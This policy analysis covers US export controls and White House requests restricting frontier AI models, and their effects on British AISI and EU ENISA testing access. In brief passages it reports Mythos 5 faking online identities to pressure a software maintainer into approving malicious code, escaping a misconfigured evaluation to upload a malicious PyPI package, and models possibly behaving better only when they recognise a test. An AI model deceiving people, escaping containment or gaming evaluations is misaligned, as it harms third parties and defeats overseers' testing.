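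Politics may also have influenced the order. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. These facts make retaliation plausible but don't establish it. Within two weeks the White House also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, to restrict a model, but didn't order it to.

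More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other models had the same capability, what evidence the department had used and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

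The European Commission responded within days, saying on 14 June that it was assessing the effect on European users and warning that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the next day that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She called for cooperation on powerful models, but also said the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty. The European Union had little else to bargain with at that point, and ENISA had to wait months for access to Mythos.

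### How access came back

The government first restored access for selected American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 without a licence to an approved list of organisations. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. The restrictions on Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, did not change.

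On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on releasing current and future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

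Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised designated US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Foreign governments gained nothing comparable. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on extending Mythos 5 to Glasswing's international partners, so the government kept some influence over foreign access even without a licence requirement.

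### How a letter to one company became an export control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items and the countries to which exporting them requires a licence.

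BIS can also act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence for certain transactions. BIS holds no public consultation and does not have to publish the letter. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says the letters usually name particular customers and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

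Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this section, and the House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the act requires before it identifies such a technology. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but finds no precedent for using such a rule against every foreigner in the world.

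The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. A French engineer with a green card can therefore see material that a French colleague on a temporary visa may need a licence to see.

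The Biden administration had tried a more conventional control in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put model weights on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and announced that it would rescind it, saying it would have stifled American innovation. When officials wanted to restrict Fable 5 a year later, they had no working category for model weights and relied on a letter to one company instead.

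### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A foreigner who uses a model on an American server probably does not receive an export under the rules as BIS interpreted them until June 2026. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website after the order. The same reasoning applies to foreigners inside the country, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling it a release when a user sends a prompt and gets an answer stretches the term considerably, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

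The department might reply that distillation lets foreigners copy a model's abilities from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The comparison works well for a tester who sends a few thousand questions. It is less convincing for the Chinese companies accused of deliberately distilling Claude on a large scale. But the department could address that danger by limiting bulk use, and the June order applied even to someone who asked a single question.

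Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain items, and working attack code might qualify. This could justify blocking particular answers, but to justify a ban on every answer, the department would also have to show that the safeguards could not stop the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than their outputs, and according to Mayer Brown, it did not identify any controlled items that the models were necessary to develop or use.

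Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department clearer power over remote access. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The act would let the department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they cannot buy, but the wording is broad enough to cover AI models. The bill was still pending in the Senate at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see it as a sign that the department did not already have this power. Their inference is reasonable, although legislators sometimes pass a law simply to remove doubt.

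Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada and a customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to vacate the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later but reserved the right to reimpose them, so its claim to control the use of a hosted model still matters to any foreign government planning tests.

### A British tester and a British employee

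If a British civil servant in London tests an American model through an API, then under BIS's long-standing view the developer exports nothing and needs no licence. The same reasoning should apply to a helpful-only version, since removing the safeguards does not move the weights or the code. Sending source code or weights to London would be an ordinary export of technology, and whether it needed a licence would depend on whether a control applied to that technology for Britain. The 2025 rule designed to control weights was abandoned. Between 12 and 30 June, however, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the civil servant use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 at all.

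If the same civil servant flies to San Francisco and types the same prompts at the developer's office, the ordinary answer does not change. The deemed-export rule now applies because the visitor is on American soil, but the model's answers still do not release its underlying technology. Under 2016 BIS guidance, a glimpse of code on someone's screen is not necessarily a release either. But an engineer who went through a safeguard's source code with the visitor could well be making a deemed export to Britain. The June order barred the visitor from using the models in San Francisco, as it did in London. The Remote Access Security Act could also apply in both places if the model ran on a server somewhere else, because its definition depends on where the item is, not on whether the user has crossed a border.

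A British employee of the developer is in a different position, because the job may involve handling the weights directly. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, such access is probably a release of technology. The deemed-export rule does not apply if the employee is a US permanent resident. But if the employee has only a temporary work visa, the company is probably making a deemed export to Britain and needs a licence if a control covers the weights, as one did under the June order. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

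The letter of 26 June gave this employee partial relief before the civil servant got any. Anthropic's foreign staff could again work on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The licence requirement for Fable 5, the version designed for the public, stayed in place for four more days, during which a British engineer still could not use it.

### From orders to requests

While the Anthropic order was still in force, the White House restricted an OpenAI model without using export law. Its offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

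OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. The first group had about 20 partners, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it did not think this process should become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and global partners. The company complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a wider release.

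Because OpenAI received a request rather than an order, it could have refused without breaking a licence requirement. But it had just watched the government force a competitor's best models offline, so it had good reason to think that refusing could hurt its business. An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order, because there is no written rule that a customer like Legion LegalTech could ask a court to strike down.

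In July CNBC reported that the government would go further and approve the lists of partners who get early access to the most capable models. Anthropic had chosen its own partners for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had done so for a similar programme, Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarises CNBC's account, which relied on two unnamed people. One of them said the White House would decide which companies could use new models through Gold Eagle, a newly launched clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

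A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases, saying that companies work with the government voluntarily and decide the timing themselves, according to Quartz (2026). This does not directly contradict CNBC's report, because a government can let a company choose its public release date and still decide who sees the model first. But for GPT-5.6, the approval of early users did affect the timing, since OpenAI held back the general release during the preview.

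Sacks had defended the June order but worried about the wider policy. On the day of CNBC's report, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks warned that America could lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules other countries would not follow. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the White House went over its unpublished testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

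The executive order does not specify whether an allied government's testers can count as trusted partners, or whether they may see a model before American agencies have finished with it. A foreign institute could have a good relationship with a developer and still not know whether the US government would let the developer share its next model. AISI was in that position in September, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from it.

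## The White House hold on British testing, September to October 2026

In September 2026 news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The White House dropped the request in October. The request was informal, and most public information about it comes from unnamed officials and the British minister who lobbied against it.

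### Which models AISI missed

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic made Fable 5.1 available to the public but gave the less restricted Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. It did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before the launch. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

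The Financial Times broke the story, and by 9 September it was causing alarm in Britain. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) described fears that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not explain why AISI lacked the model. Jones reports that AISI still tested another American company's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in the week of Anthropic's launch. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and OpenAI rates its hacking ability as "critical".

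The White House request became public on 24 September, 15 days after the first reports about Mythos 5.1 spread. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

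Politico read the Mythos 5.1 decision as a sign that Anthropic had complied with the request, but without a date for the request, outsiders can't tell which came first. Some evidence suggests that the government was already involved. Anthropic's launch announcement said it was coordinating with the US government to bring in international partners, and in June the company had promised to work with the government on future releases. Anthropic also had its own reason. It paused some external cyber evaluations after AI agents went beyond the limits of AISI's hacking test in July, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). But private firms still tested the new model, including Trajectory Labs, which spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. The pause therefore explains the decision only if Anthropic applied it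 to AISI and not to those firms.

Mythos 5.1 is the only model confirmed to have been withheld from British testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three models the companies launched on 22 September and counted a second refusal by Anthropic. Neither company confirmed this, so OpenAI may never have withheld a model.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access |
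|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Anthropic withheld it |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | AISI tested it in the week of its release |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unconfirmed report of a refusal |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed report of a refusal |

### The reversal and what followed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed course and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the change on 12 October.

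AISI waited longer for Mythos 5.1 than the 17 days between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The institute still lacked the model more than three weeks after the model's launch. If it had to wait for the reversal, the delay was at least 40 days.

AISI and Anthropic continued to work together, and in late October both published investigations of the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have recognised they were being tested, in which case the improvement could disappear in real use. The disagreement implies that AISI had examined some newer models by then, though not necessarily before their release.

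Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after British testers' access had been restored. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos through recently expanded programmes. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, does not mention AISI, so it doesn't show whether British testers had access to the model before its release.

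### The case for testing at home first

The White House said it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing new models with partners. A senior official gave Politico another reason: "Because they're American companies".

If US agencies can search their own networks with a model like Mythos 5.1 for a few weeks before attackers get anything similar, they can fix some of the faults in time. Defenders need the head start because they have to fix every fault that matters, while an attacker may need only one. Mythos 5.1 is very good at turning a software fault into a working attack. In one test, Anthropic gave it crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser, running without some of its usual defences. The model built a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Anthropic's Opus 5.

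This is a good argument for keeping the model from potential attackers. To apply it to AISI, the White House also has to believe that a British test would make an attack on US systems more likely. A leak could do that, even if AISI never held the weights. The American organisations with access carry a similar risk, and in June the government approved more than 100 of them for Mythos 5. If the list for Mythos 5.1 was about as long, adding AISI would have lengthened it by about 1%. AISI might have had deeper access than most of the others, so its share of the risk could be larger than 1%, but it would probably still be small.

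A test can also do harm directly, and AISI's record on this gave the White House better grounds for concern. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, during the July test, invented online identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. An American official could fairly have asked for better containment before AISI received a stronger model. But the official who spoke to Politico gave a different reason for the hold, and testing in the United States first would not remove this danger, because the model was trying to deceive a person and no patch to US systems would have prevented that.

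The dates also weaken the American argument. The executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies up to 30 days with a dangerous model before the first trusted partners outside government receive it. Mythos 5.1 reached American organisations on 1 September. If it went through that process, the agencies had already had their time with it, so a rule that they test first cannot explain why AISI still lacked the model in late September. The wider aim of securing US systems might explain it, since fixing faults takes longer than finding them. But large networks always need more patching, so a hold that lasts until US systems are secure could continue indefinitely.

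The official also said that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's history makes it hard to believe that such a policy had previously kept British testers waiting. The institute and its American counterpart tested models together in 2024, and AISI helped to attack Fable 5 before its launch in June. Ticong points out that AISI was also able to test Mythos 5 when only selected US organisations could otherwise use it. American agencies may have seen each of those models a little earlier, so the official could be right in a narrow sense, but the policy would still have allowed AISI to test them.

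### What a delay costs Britain

For much of the software that Britain uses, a wait of a few weeks may do little harm. If an American agency finds a fault in Windows and Microsoft fixes it, the update protects British computers too. But American agencies have little reason to search for faults in software that only Britain runs, such as its tax and benefits systems. Narayan said that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots, and he set up a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks. Stronger models would probably find more, but the people who defend those systems would need access to the models. AISI helps these defenders indirectly, by warning them what attackers will soon be able to do.

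AISI could not get that warning from the public product. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a hacking request, the request usually goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. From 1 September AISI could use a public account to test how well the safeguards worked, but not to measure Fable 5.1's full hacking ability.

A more certain loss was the chance to improve the product before its release. Ticong notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. Given its record of getting past safeguards, AISI might have found a weakness in Fable 5.1 that Anthropic could have fixed before outsiders could exploit it. That would have benefited Americans as much as the British, so the hold was also a loss for US security.

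Making AISI test after US agencies can amount to refusing it access if too little time is left before release. Suppose a developer sets aside 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it. If US agencies use 15 of them, AISI can still do useful work in the rest, but if they use all 30, AISI gets no pre-release test, even though nobody has formally refused one. As Politico described the September request, companies were to wait until the US government had finished testing, so the US government would decide how long the delay lasted.

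A test after release also loses value as newer models arrive. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 just 69 days after Mythos 5.1. If AISI waited until 11 October, it missed 40 of those days, or 58% of the time Mythos 5.1 was the newest model of its kind. A week's delay would have been much easier for Britain to accept.

The US government could give Britain its findings rather than the model, as it did in December, when it briefed Britain's cyber agency on the weaknesses in widely used cryptography. A briefing may be enough for Britain to begin protecting itself, but the US government decides what it covers and when it happens.

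### What Britain could offer or threaten

Britain's best bargaining asset is AISI's skill. Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, while its American counterpart had no permanent leader in November. AISI can give Washington extra experienced testers and an independent opinion, such as its view on why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Britain could also offer stricter containment, or a promise to report serious faults to the US government first.

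It isn't clear which argument worked. Stan mentions no British concession in the account of the reversal. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, credited the recent King Charles summit on AI with bringing ministers and technology executives together. American policy was also changing. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. In the story carried by The Straits Times, Reuters interpreted the reversal as a softer stance on international AI safety.

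Threats would have been less useful. Parliament could ban the sale of a frontier model in Britain until AISI has tested it. A developer facing both that ban and a White House hold would probably delay its British launch. British hospitals, banks and security teams would then go without the best models while their American counterparts used them. The developer would lose some sales, but the White House, which requested the hold, would lose very little.

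Britain can also seek international regulation. The government was preparing to push for this and for tougher AI security measures, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). An international agreement could take years, though, and would need American support to bind American developers.

Britain also cannot rely entirely on Google DeepMind, the frontier developer based in London. DeepMind has promised AISI priority access, and Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic. But DeepMind belongs to an American company, so the official's reasoning would apply to it too.

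### Access without a remedy

OpenAI had let AISI test its most advanced model only weeks before the request became public, and no developer's secrets were known to have leaked from AISI. But the memorandums that British ministers signed with the developers are not legally binding, so they gave the institute no enforceable right to test the next model.

A challenge to the White House would have been just as difficult because, as with GPT-5.6 in June, there was only an informal request and no order for a court to strike down.

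The October reversal restored AISI's access but gave it no stronger legal claim to that access. The White House could make the same request before the next release, and AISI might not learn of it until the model did not arrive. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

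## The European Union's five-month negotiation over Mythos

The European Union had spent five months trying to get access to any version of Mythos by the time Britain's testers missed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, and the European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

### From exclusion to an offer

Anthropic started Project Glasswing with eleven large technology companies and about forty other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. AISI could also test Mythos, and British financial institutions got access during the spring, but no EU body did. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning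 that Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use every day.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked Virkkunen to get ENISA access to the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the hearing on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was less worried because companies were already successfully patching their own software with weaker models.

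George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, then wrote to the Commission to offer OpenAI's own model for finding and exploiting security flaws. This weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, since the Commission now had another supplier. ENISA later received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

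Anthropic and the Commission held four or five meetings, and EU officials flew to San Francisco for one on 29 May. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported this on 1 June. The next day Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing.

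### What ENISA agreed to

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos before the terms were settled. An ENISA spokesperson said the conditions were "still being agreed", and a source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the priority was a framework guaranteeing secure access on the European side. The EU had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards before ENISA could start, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that every new member had to meet the company's security requirements but did not list them.

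Neither side has published the final agreement. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that it limits ENISA to defensive use and excludes Mythos 5.1, a better model that Anthropic had released nine days before the agency received Mythos 5. Glasswing members usually reach Mythos through Anthropic's API or an American cloud service, so ENISA probably sends requests to a hosted model and does not hold the weights. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that nobody has said which configuration the agency is testing.

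The limit to defensive use could considerably restrict ENISA's tests. Anthropic counts penetration testing, in which defenders simulate an attack on their own systems, as defensive work, so ENISA could probably use Mythos to look for ways into an EU institution's network. But to learn how much the model would help a criminal, a tester has to make the requests a criminal would make, as AISI does. If the agreement rules that out, ENISA will have a privileged customer's access but will be unable to evaluate the model independently.

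ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are building a secure platform for such work. The European Commission (2026) says it will include simulated environments. These would be useful with Mythos 5, because Anthropic disclosed on 9 September that the model had reached the open internet during a misconfigured evaluation and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. But the platform was due only at the end of 2026, so Anthropic can't have made its completion a condition of access.

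### Why it took so long

ENISA got access to Mythos 156 days after Anthropic announced the model. The company took about 54 days to make an offer, and the two sides discussed terms for another 12 days before the 18-day US export order began. ENISA waited 72 more days after the order ended, almost half the total.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) describes ENISA as cut off, while the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept an earlier preview version. An ENISA official had said at the start of June that the agency did not yet have active access, so it probably lost an offer of access rather than access itself. The order was in force for 12% of the wait but may have lengthened it by less, because negotiators could keep discussing terms during that time. But American restrictions may also have contributed to the last 72 days. Techzine says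 Mythos 5 initially stayed limited to approved American organisations after the order ended.

The White House had also resisted wider access before Anthropic made its offer. At the end of April, an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed expanding Glasswing from about 50 organisations to 120. The official cited possible misuse and a shortage of computing power for the government's own use of Mythos. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If ENISA was among the candidates for the expansion, this dispute could explain about a month of the delay. The US government would then be responsible, including the June order, for up to 50 days, or about a third of the wait, plus an unknown part of the final 72 days.

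Security terms must explain some of the rest of the delay, but OpenAI's quicker agreement suggests they don't explain all of it. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, despite the model's "critical" rating for hacking, so the agency's security was evidently good enough for OpenAI. OpenAI had an advantage, because ENISA had already used its previous cyber model and the two probably had terms in place. OpenAI also shares such models more freely than Anthropic does. In April it offered one to thousands of vetted defenders, when Anthropic's Glasswing had about 50 members.

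Reports suggest that the two sides disagreed about the terms of ENISA's access as well as about security. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, describes months of wrangling over the nature and scope of that access. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) likewise says that the two sides negotiated over how far the agency could use the model.

The Commission's legal position improved on 2 August, when its powers over general-purpose models took effect. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said in May that it would use them to get Mythos if necessary. The law firm CMS questioned in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* whether the AI Act applied to Mythos when Anthropic did not offer it in Europe. Regnier's threat may still have helped, since Anthropic had other models to sell there. ENISA got access 39 days after the powers took effect,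 but the Commission has not said whether the powers made a difference.

### Who else wanted Mythos

Anthropic had hoped to include Japanese organisations in the spring expansion that the White House opposed, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, which cites the newspaper Nikkei. They joined with the June group instead. The Financial Times listed 14 countries with new members, including Japan, India, Switzerland, France and Germany, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Many of the new members were companies or non-profits, so their governments did not necessarily get access. The public bodies included NATO, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), and the Korea Internet and Security Agency, according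 to WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026).

At a private meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, and the company refused, according to a New York Times report summarised in Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

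In early June Anthropic also revoked the access of one existing member, SK Telecom, immediately after the White House asked it to. SK Telecom is South Korea's largest mobile operator and an investor in Anthropic. US officials were worried about the Chinese interests of its parent, SK Group. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the operator itself earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there.

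The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic submitted 111 organisations for government approval, then added 50 more without promptly telling officials. While checking the additions, officials identified a Korean operator with suspected links to China. The resulting dispute contributed to the June order, which also stopped ENISA from getting Mythos 5. A developer that admits one government or company too casually can therefore lose the right to serve all the others.

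### How one grant leads to another

Companies refused to give Britain their model weights in 2023 because they feared setting a precedent. That fear arises because each government treats the access another has received as the minimum it should get. To refuse one government what it gave another, a developer must then point to a difference between them that it is willing to defend in public.

European governments demanded Mythos after British and American organisations had it. In July, five weeks after Anthropic's offer to ENISA, the Commission announced a "blueprint" for access to advanced models. The blueprint will set criteria for access by EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. One agency's request could therefore be followed by hundreds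 more. In its plan, the Commission also complains that developers often do not explain their criteria for limiting access.

Anthropic refused China's request for access after admitting Britain's testers, which shows that a developer can admit one government and still refuse another. Refusing China was easy because Anthropic does not sell Claude there and the US government wanted it to refuse. It would be much harder to refuse a country with a large market, friendly relations with Washington and poor security.

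A developer that refuses access to all foreign governments to avoid setting a precedent also takes a risk, because it may help create a competitor. During the standoff, the French bank BNP Paribas and the French developer Mistral began work on a European alternative to Mythos.

### Finding a principle for refusal

Anthropic chose Glasswing members by how much harm an attack on their software could do. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion works for the maker of an operating system, but almost any large government can say that millions of people depend on its computers. A developer needs another principle to choose between governments, and each obvious principle would give access to a different group of them.

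| Principle | AISI | ENISA | A small ally with weak security | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the home government | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meeting a security standard | Probably | Probably | No | Possibly |
| Legal power over the developer | No | No, but the AI Office qualifies | Only if it passes a law | Only if the developer sells there |
| Testing skill | Yes | Uncertain | Probably not | Possibly |
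| Reciprocity | Yes, through Google DeepMind | Partly, through Mistral | No | Yes |

Giving access to allies is the easiest principle to defend in Washington. But the developer does not decide who counts as an ally, that status can change quickly, and an alliance does not make a ministry's computers secure. The June order treated British officials the same as Russian ones, and South Korea's alliance with the United States did not protect SK Telecom. The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at their summit in June, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* found no concrete progress a month later.

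A security standard deals with that problem and gives a rejected government something it can fix. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for such a shared framework. However, the standard mainly protects against outsiders. China's security services might keep thieves out very well and still copy everything they learned for their own use.

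Granting access based on legal power is a clear principle, since a developer can say that it obeys the law wherever it operates. But it would shut out AISI, the most experienced foreign tester, and encourage more countries to pass statutes demanding access.

Choosing testers by skill helps the developer, because skilled testers find faults that the developer can fix. It also favours those who already have access, because testers learn by working on strong models. ENISA is a small agency, and the AI Office began enforcing its rules with 36 people. Either could fail a skills test now but pass after a year of practice.

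Under reciprocity, a government would get access to foreign models if it let foreigners examine its own country's models. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would get nothing. China would have a good claim because many of its best models have open weights that anyone can download. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are already testing some of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*).

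No single principle would give both AISI and ENISA access while excluding China and the insecure ally, but requiring applicants to be allies and to meet a security standard would. Glasswing comes close to this, since US officials vet the list and Anthropic sets security requirements. The US government could still change its mind, which leaves the developer exposed, but the developer can explain every refusal in terms an applicant would understand.

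### Ten requests

Suppose ten governments ask a developer for the same confidential details of its safeguards. For each government *i*, the developer estimates the chance *s* of a serious leak or theft in a year, and the chance *l* that the country's courts or ministries force disclosure beyond what the agreement allows. If all these risks are independent, the chance of at least one unwanted disclosure is one minus the chance that none happens:

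*total risk* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *l*₁) × (1 − *s*₂)(1 − *l*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₙ)(1 − *l*ₙ)

The figures in this table are invented. The last column shows the total if the developer admits the governments in order.

| Government | Leak or theft | Legal compulsion | Total risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| B | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| C | 1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 5.8% |
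| E | 1% | 2% | 8.7% |
| F | 2% | 1% | 11.4% |
| G | 2% | 3% | 15.8% |
| H | 4% | 2% | 20.7% |
| I | 4% | 5% | 27.7% |
| J | 8% | 6% | 37.5% |

Admitting A alone carries a 1% risk. If admitting A makes it impossible to refuse the other nine, the risk rises to 37.5%. Even if the chance of that happening is only one in five, the expected risk is 8.3%, about eight times the risk from A alone. A developer can therefore have a reason to refuse a government it trusts completely.

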